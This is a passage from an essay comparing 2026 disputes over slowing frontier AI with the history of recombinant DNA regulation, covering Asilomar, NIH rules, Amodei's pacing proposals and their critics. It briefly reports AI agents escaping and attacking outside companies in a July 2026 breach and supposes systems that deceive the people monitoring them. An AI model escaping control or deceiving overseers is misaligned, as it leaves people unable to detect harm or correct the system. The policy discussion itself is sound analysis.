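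Those restrictions make his third step harder. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should help slow the race while the other side is trying to keep China behind.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July letter, argues the opposite. According to Axios, he drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Trump and Zhao can both be right, because falling behind and moving ahead recklessly are separate dangers.

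Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can judge its own products and hold back the dangerous ones, without an agreement that would also delay safe ones. Meta's delay shows that a company can act alone, but one company's caution does not stop a careless competitor from releasing a dangerous model.

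Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call with a reservation. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the July breach, because it involved a model OpenAI had not released.

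Other critics doubt the forecasts behind the appeals. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three texts. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would wipe out humanity and wants a halt or strict international controls. Another is by the investor Marc Andreessen, who treats technology as the solution to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts the needs of marginalised communities first. Oldenburg and Papyshev object to treating any one future as inevitable, because this narrows the choices governments consider. They recommend pragmatic regulation over policy based on speculative predictions.

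The comparison uses only one text for each position, so it can't show how common each position is, and it predates the events of 2026. Part of the charge of speculation no longer holds, because agents escaped and attacked outside companies in the breach. Amodei's prediction of vastly greater damage within a year can still be criticized as speculative. Even a correct forecast can also distract from existing harms, such as surveillance and biased decisions.

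Someone can doubt that superintelligence is near and still want certain kinds of AI stopped, so such doubts don't necessarily make them an ally of Andreessen or Trump. The Distributed AI Research Institute thinks people should be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. This objection is about legitimacy, and making models safer would not resolve it.

### New proposals in November

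OpenAI had resumed training by October, but the debate turned to legislation. On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

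The speed limit is the most concrete part. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the proposed law, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a company trained three such models a year, the voluntary rule would require 42 days of waiting, and the law would require 180 to 270. Progress would be delayed by less than these totals, because researchers could presumably keep using the previous model while they waited.

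Common Dreams also reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, which named conditions for lifting its ban. It seems unlikely to become law soon. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says that the incoming Congress, with its Democratic majority, improves the chances of a law on AI development, but that Trump could veto one.

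*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, makes a different criticism. It welcomes much of the plan but asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, he objects only to pausing alone. Otherwise, his case rests on the benefits of AI and on his belief that Anthropic can build it safely, for which thezvi finds no adequate argument. The post also says that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised. Punto Informatico reports that, since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access at Anthropic similar to that of employees.

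OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities. The limits could change as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past each capability threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the stronger version of the precautionary principle does. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make an agreement easier to check, but a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards would take judgement.

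OpenAI adds that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. These statements commit the company to little while it keeps training models, but they show that developers can return to the question of whether to build a technology long after they began building it.

### Had the objections ever gone away?

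Support for precaution continued between the appeals. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed duties before training began, and the 2025 statement came nine months before the breach. *Method, Mind, and Morality* draws on news articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and on 57 interviews with AI professionals from 2021 and 2023. It identifies whether to slow down or speed up AI as a central part of one of three main debates. The study did not measure how each argument's share changed, but it shows that the disagreement existed well before 2026.

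Opinion polls point the same way, although the best series is only indirect evidence. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 50 per cent in 2025, so concern stayed high after the 2023 letter had dropped out of the news. But people can worry about AI in daily life without wanting developers to stop training new models, so these figures don't show whether support for a pause changed. They also end before the breach.

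Calls to slow frontier AI regained attention in 2026, and their most prominent new advocates were people who built the technology. It is harder to say whether these calls also became a larger share of the dispute, because accusations of broken rules multiplied in the same months, from the Midas Project's complaint in February to California's lawsuit in November. Nobody appears to have counted the two kinds of claim together, so calls to slow down could have risen sharply in number while falling as a share of the total.

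## How far does the biotechnology comparison carry over to frontier AI?

The biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to do that research themselves, and similarly, many of the people asking for a way to slow AI in 2026 were building it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Grace that found parallels between the concerns at the 1975 Asilomar conference and concerns about AI. In both cases, the concerns were about fairly new risks from a new technology, and reasoning about those risks was complicated. These parallels describe how a dispute starts but are little help in predicting how it will develop, because nanotechnology also brought new and complicated risks and never became a mass controversy.

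### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, held a conference on AI at Asilomar. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up a list of principles from published reports, revised it after surveying the participants, and had small groups rewrite it at the meeting. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

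The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 principles for developing AI, none of which is a call to stop. Five concern research, 13 concern ethics and values, and five concern the longer term. Under these principles, for example, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI systems designed to improve themselves should be under strict control.

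The biologists' statement of 1975 was much more specific than the AI principles. It specified which kind of laboratory and which kind of bacterium an experiment with mouse DNA required, so an inspector could check compliance. Under the AI principle on safety, systems should be safe and secure, "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". It would be very hard to show that a company had broken that principle. The vague wording probably helped the organisers reach 90 per cent agreement, but it left little basis for disputes over compliance.

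Even the signatories of the Asilomar AI Principles disagreed about what mattered. One principle is to avoid assuming an upper limit on what AI will be able to do. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, feared that it would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended it, saying that computer scientists often plan for the worst case. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two principles on transparency covered only the causes of harm and the use of AI in court decisions.

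Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, infer from the history of recombinant DNA that the experts who write the first principles for a technology also decide what the public debate will be about. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA focused on laboratory accidents. They argue that the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI focused on the distant prospect of superintelligence, which drew attention away from harms that automated systems were already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. Prominent critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were not at the 2017 conference.

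Blue and Hogan also think the Asilomar model suits AI even less than it suited biology. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 conference, whereas Blue and Hogan describe the organisers of the 2017 AI meeting as wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI. They quote Paul Berg's 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for researchers and the public to agree on how to regulate it. Many of the original organisers attended a reunion in 2000, where participants concluded that the model no longer fitted biotechnology either. Opinion had become polarised, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

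The weakest part of this criticism is the claim that the principles strengthen the industry's control. Blue and Hogan object that even the institute's 2023 letter gave the laboratories a leading role in writing the rules. But in 2025, after their article appeared, the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, which is hard to explain as serving the companies' interests.

### Comparisons with several technologies

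The most systematic comparison, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, thinks the best precedent depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If it poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, controls on equipment may fail, and genetic engineering is the better guide because its rules grew out of researchers' shared norms.

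Vermeer infers from the 1974 pause that a moratorium needs agreement about the risks. The biologists involved were a small community with a narrow technical problem. Their successors found agreement harder after 2013, when the CRISPR tool made gene editing far more precise. Scientists soon called for a halt to heritable changes in human DNA, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and he was later sentenced to three years in prison for it. When scientists proposed a moratorium again in 2019, many leading colleagues opposed it. By then more people had a stake, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety.

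Vermeer therefore expected a pause on AI to fail without something like an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious to the public. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work for days or weeks afterwards, but the industry did not agree on a moratorium. This fits Vermeer's view, although the break-in did little damage and may not have been the kind of incident he had in mind.

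For about two decades, the US government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones, but motivated foreign users obtained them anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business. The weaker versions made for export also left security flaws, some of which researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of relying on control over things that people can copy, including software and model weights. If he is right, a developer could obey a rule on guarding its weights and the dispute would shift to whether the rule achieves anything.

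*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a different lesson from the local hearings that followed the 1975 conference, arguing that self-policing by experts is never enough. Residents of Cambridge, Ann Arbor, Princeton and several other towns examined the biologists' rules for themselves instead of simply adopting them. Cambridge later became such a centre of biotechnology that people called it "Genetown". This is good evidence that public scrutiny need not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that scrutiny helped, because Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT.

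In *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, Klaessig (2021) compares how technologies mature. He starts with the promises developers make to attract investment, which can later hinder acceptance. Advocates of nanotechnology promised unique phenomena, a claim that challenged regulators' usual methods. Biotechnology's promises caused less of this difficulty because researchers and regulators had learned the same biology. Klaessig uses driverless cars to sketch a path for AI, and recommends learning from earlier experience with automation.

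By this reasoning, a company that promises machines more capable than people prompts people to ask whether any existing rule covers them. But driverless cars are a poor substitute for frontier models, because a car has one job and anyone can count its miles and crashes, while a general-purpose model has no such obvious measure.

### Experience with a model that is about to be replaced

Millions of clones without a known accident reassured biologists partly because the later experiments were much like the earlier ones. If AI agents complete a million tasks without breaking into anyone's computers, then by the rule used earlier for collapsing roofs, the true rate of break-ins is unlikely to be much above 3 in a million. After ten million such tasks, the limit falls to 3 in ten million. But if the developer replaces the model after every million tasks, and experience with one model is no guide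 to the next, the limit stays at 3 in a million however long the developer operates. The real situation is probably in between, because successive models have a lot in common.

A record of experience with AI models can quickly become outdated. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to reach the "high" level on OpenAI's own scale of cybersecurity capability, so experience with OpenAI's earlier models was limited to models below that level. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later involved an unreleased model that customers had no experience with.

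A long record with a single model can mislead too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a model that seems safe can become dangerous when someone connects it to unrestricted tools, purchasing systems or laboratory equipment. The recombinant DNA rules dealt with a similar problem by approving particular combinations of bacterium and plasmid, but AI users can connect a model to new tools whenever they like. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) adds that AI "can misuse itself", a danger it says is absent from other technologies. The calculation above assumes that somebody would notice a break-in, which is less certain if the system can deceive the people watching it.

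All this should make a shift away from precaution slower and only partial. People may stop worrying about a model that has been in use for two years and start worrying about its replacement. New models also give journalists a reason to return to the subject, so attention is less likely to fade, although readers may eventually tire of announcements.

Biotechnology also kept producing new techniques, but the disputes over them did not undo the agreement that cloning genes in the K-12 strain was safe. CRISPR reopened the question of altering human embryos, and in 2018 the European Court of Justice cited the lack of experience with targeted changes when it ruled on gene-edited crops. Recombinant DNA is now a routine laboratory technique, and researchers argue about newer ones.

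AI could follow the same pattern, with settled rules for familiar models and a continuing argument about the newest. But CRISPR did not replace cloning in E. coli K-12, so biologists could still use their old safety record. When an AI company moves its customers to a new model, much of the old model's safety record loses its value.

AI and biotechnology are also becoming harder to treat as separate cases. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy, 76 per cent of whom considered the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar again, this time to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the meeting's secretariat adopted a set of principles (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and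 Biological Security*, 2026). An outbreak that investigators traced to an AI model's advice would probably revive the disputes over both technologies.

### In wide use and still changing

Maturity, as defined at the start, combines routine use, technical stability and operating experience. These three rose together for recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1983, but they have diverged for frontier AI. The entries below are rough judgements.

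| Sign of maturity | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Recombinant DNA, 1983 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Limited | Thousands of laboratories | Wide, for released models |
| Technical stability | Low | High for work with K-12 | Low; developers keep training more capable models |
| Operating experience | About four years | Millions of clones | Plentiful for older models, thin for the newest |

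Wide use alone is a poor sign of maturity, as the history of the lie detector shows. John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, developed his version in 1921. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American courts mostly kept its results out of trials, while employers used it to screen job applicants. In 1983, a congressional research office found limited evidence that such tests worked, but estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million of them a year for hiring.

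When a technology is widely used but still changing, people can argue about compliance and precaution at the same time. In the summer of 2026, the European Commission was asking companies for missing summaries of the training material for products already on the market, while employees of AI companies were asking for a way to slow the development of future models. This makes a partial shift more likely than a complete one. But biotechnology also offers a counterexample here. American farmers were already growing modified crops on a large scale when breeders introduced gene editing, and the new technique did not make the older crops controversial again.

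The biotechnology comparison is hard to apply partly because a model stops counting as frontier AI when better ones overtake it. Frontier AI therefore can't become technically stable while developers keep improving it, even if a particular model stops changing. "Recombinant DNA", by contrast, names one technique that people could follow for decades.

A fairer comparison would be between frontier AI and the newest genetic techniques of each period. Those techniques have repeatedly provoked disputes about precaution, which makes AI look less unusual. Alternatively, one could follow a single AI model for as long as people use it and compare its history with that of E. coli K-12. This second comparison would be the most likely to show the claimed shift.

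Whether frontier AI ever stabilizes depends on how AI progresses, and Fisher and Severini (2025) advise caution on that question in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disagreements about AI's long-term effects depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology in general develops. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology improves rapidly and then levels off, but believes that new ones take over and keep overall progress accelerating. If AI levels off, its safety record can catch up with its capabilities, and the history of recombinant DNA becomes a better guide. If Kurzweil is right, each safety record will go out of date sooner than the one before it.

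### Who knows how the technology works

In the 1970s, university scientists held most of the knowledge about recombinant DNA, and they published their results. Roy Curtiss could test the safety of K-12 in his own laboratory at the University of Alabama. An outsider who doubts the safety of an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission to examine it. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the same contrast between universities and private companies, noting that OpenAI withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It therefore concludes that AI needs strong public oversight and that companies should not set the rules alone.

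NIH could make most American biologists follow its guidelines because it paid for their research. AI companies don't depend on such grants, so a government that wants to bind them has to pass a law or go to court. Both routes are more public than a committee at a research agency, and Nisbet and Huge would expect ethical and social objections to be heard in legislatures. The need for legislation should therefore make arguments about legitimacy last longer than they did under NIH's rules.

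Because a few famous companies dominate frontier AI, critics know whom to accuse of breaking rules, but those companies hold most of the evidence, as the quarrel over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. Accusations may therefore increase without more of them being resolved. Disputes would then shift only partly to compliance, because people who can't find out whether a company obeys its rules have reason to keep asking whether it should have so much power.

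Biotechnology also weakens this contrast, because a few companies came to dominate modified seeds. Vermeer lists leadership by private firms as a feature that genetic engineering and AI share. That describes genetic engineering fairly well now but not in 1975, so modified crops may be a better comparison for the structure of the AI industry than the early laboratory work. Complaints about corporate control of seeds were still common decades after the crops came to market. A few companies can also be easier to inspect than thousands of laboratories, if they allow inspections.

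Knowledge of frontier AI also may not stay concentrated. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He infers that a country gains little lasting advantage by giving up safety rules for speed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who believes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as secure as Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb.

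Secrecy can even help a rival. When American physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission, Soviet scientists noticed and took the absence of new papers as confirmation that a bomb was possible. If many organisations can build powerful models, good behaviour by the famous companies will reassure people less, and disputes over precaution will last longer.

### When developers ask for restraint

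In Geels and Penna's lifecycle model, an industry first denies a problem and later accepts rules. Several AI companies instead began by describing their own technology as dangerous, and some of their leaders have since asked for legal limits on it. Critics who want AI to slow down can therefore quote the people who build it, whereas opponents of nuclear power or genetically modified crops seldom had such help from those industries. This makes a move away from precaution less likely for AI.

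Biologists called for a pause in 1974, much as others called for a pause in AI in 2023, so the comparison partly holds. Paul Berg, who led the 1974 call and so had reason to remember it favorably, later wrote that university and industry laboratories had universally observed the pause. No one makes a comparable claim about AI, and none of the leading AI companies agreed to stop in 2023.

The larger difference is that biologists became less worried as they learned more, while some AI developers became more worried. Experience reassured the biologists that their worst fears about K-12 were mistaken, and they asked for looser rules. Some wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. Dario Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, but by 2026 he was arguing for a slower pace.

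The motives of AI companies that call for restraint are harder to judge than those of scientists at public universities. A warning that a product may become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors. But the biologists had interests too, since many hoped that modest rules would keep Congress from imposing harsher ones. Requests for restraint can also lead to rules, as the biologists' letter led to NIH's guidelines, and people can then dispute whether those rules are being followed. If Congress required a waiting period for models that help build their successors, for instance, people would soon be arguing about whether a company had waited long enough.
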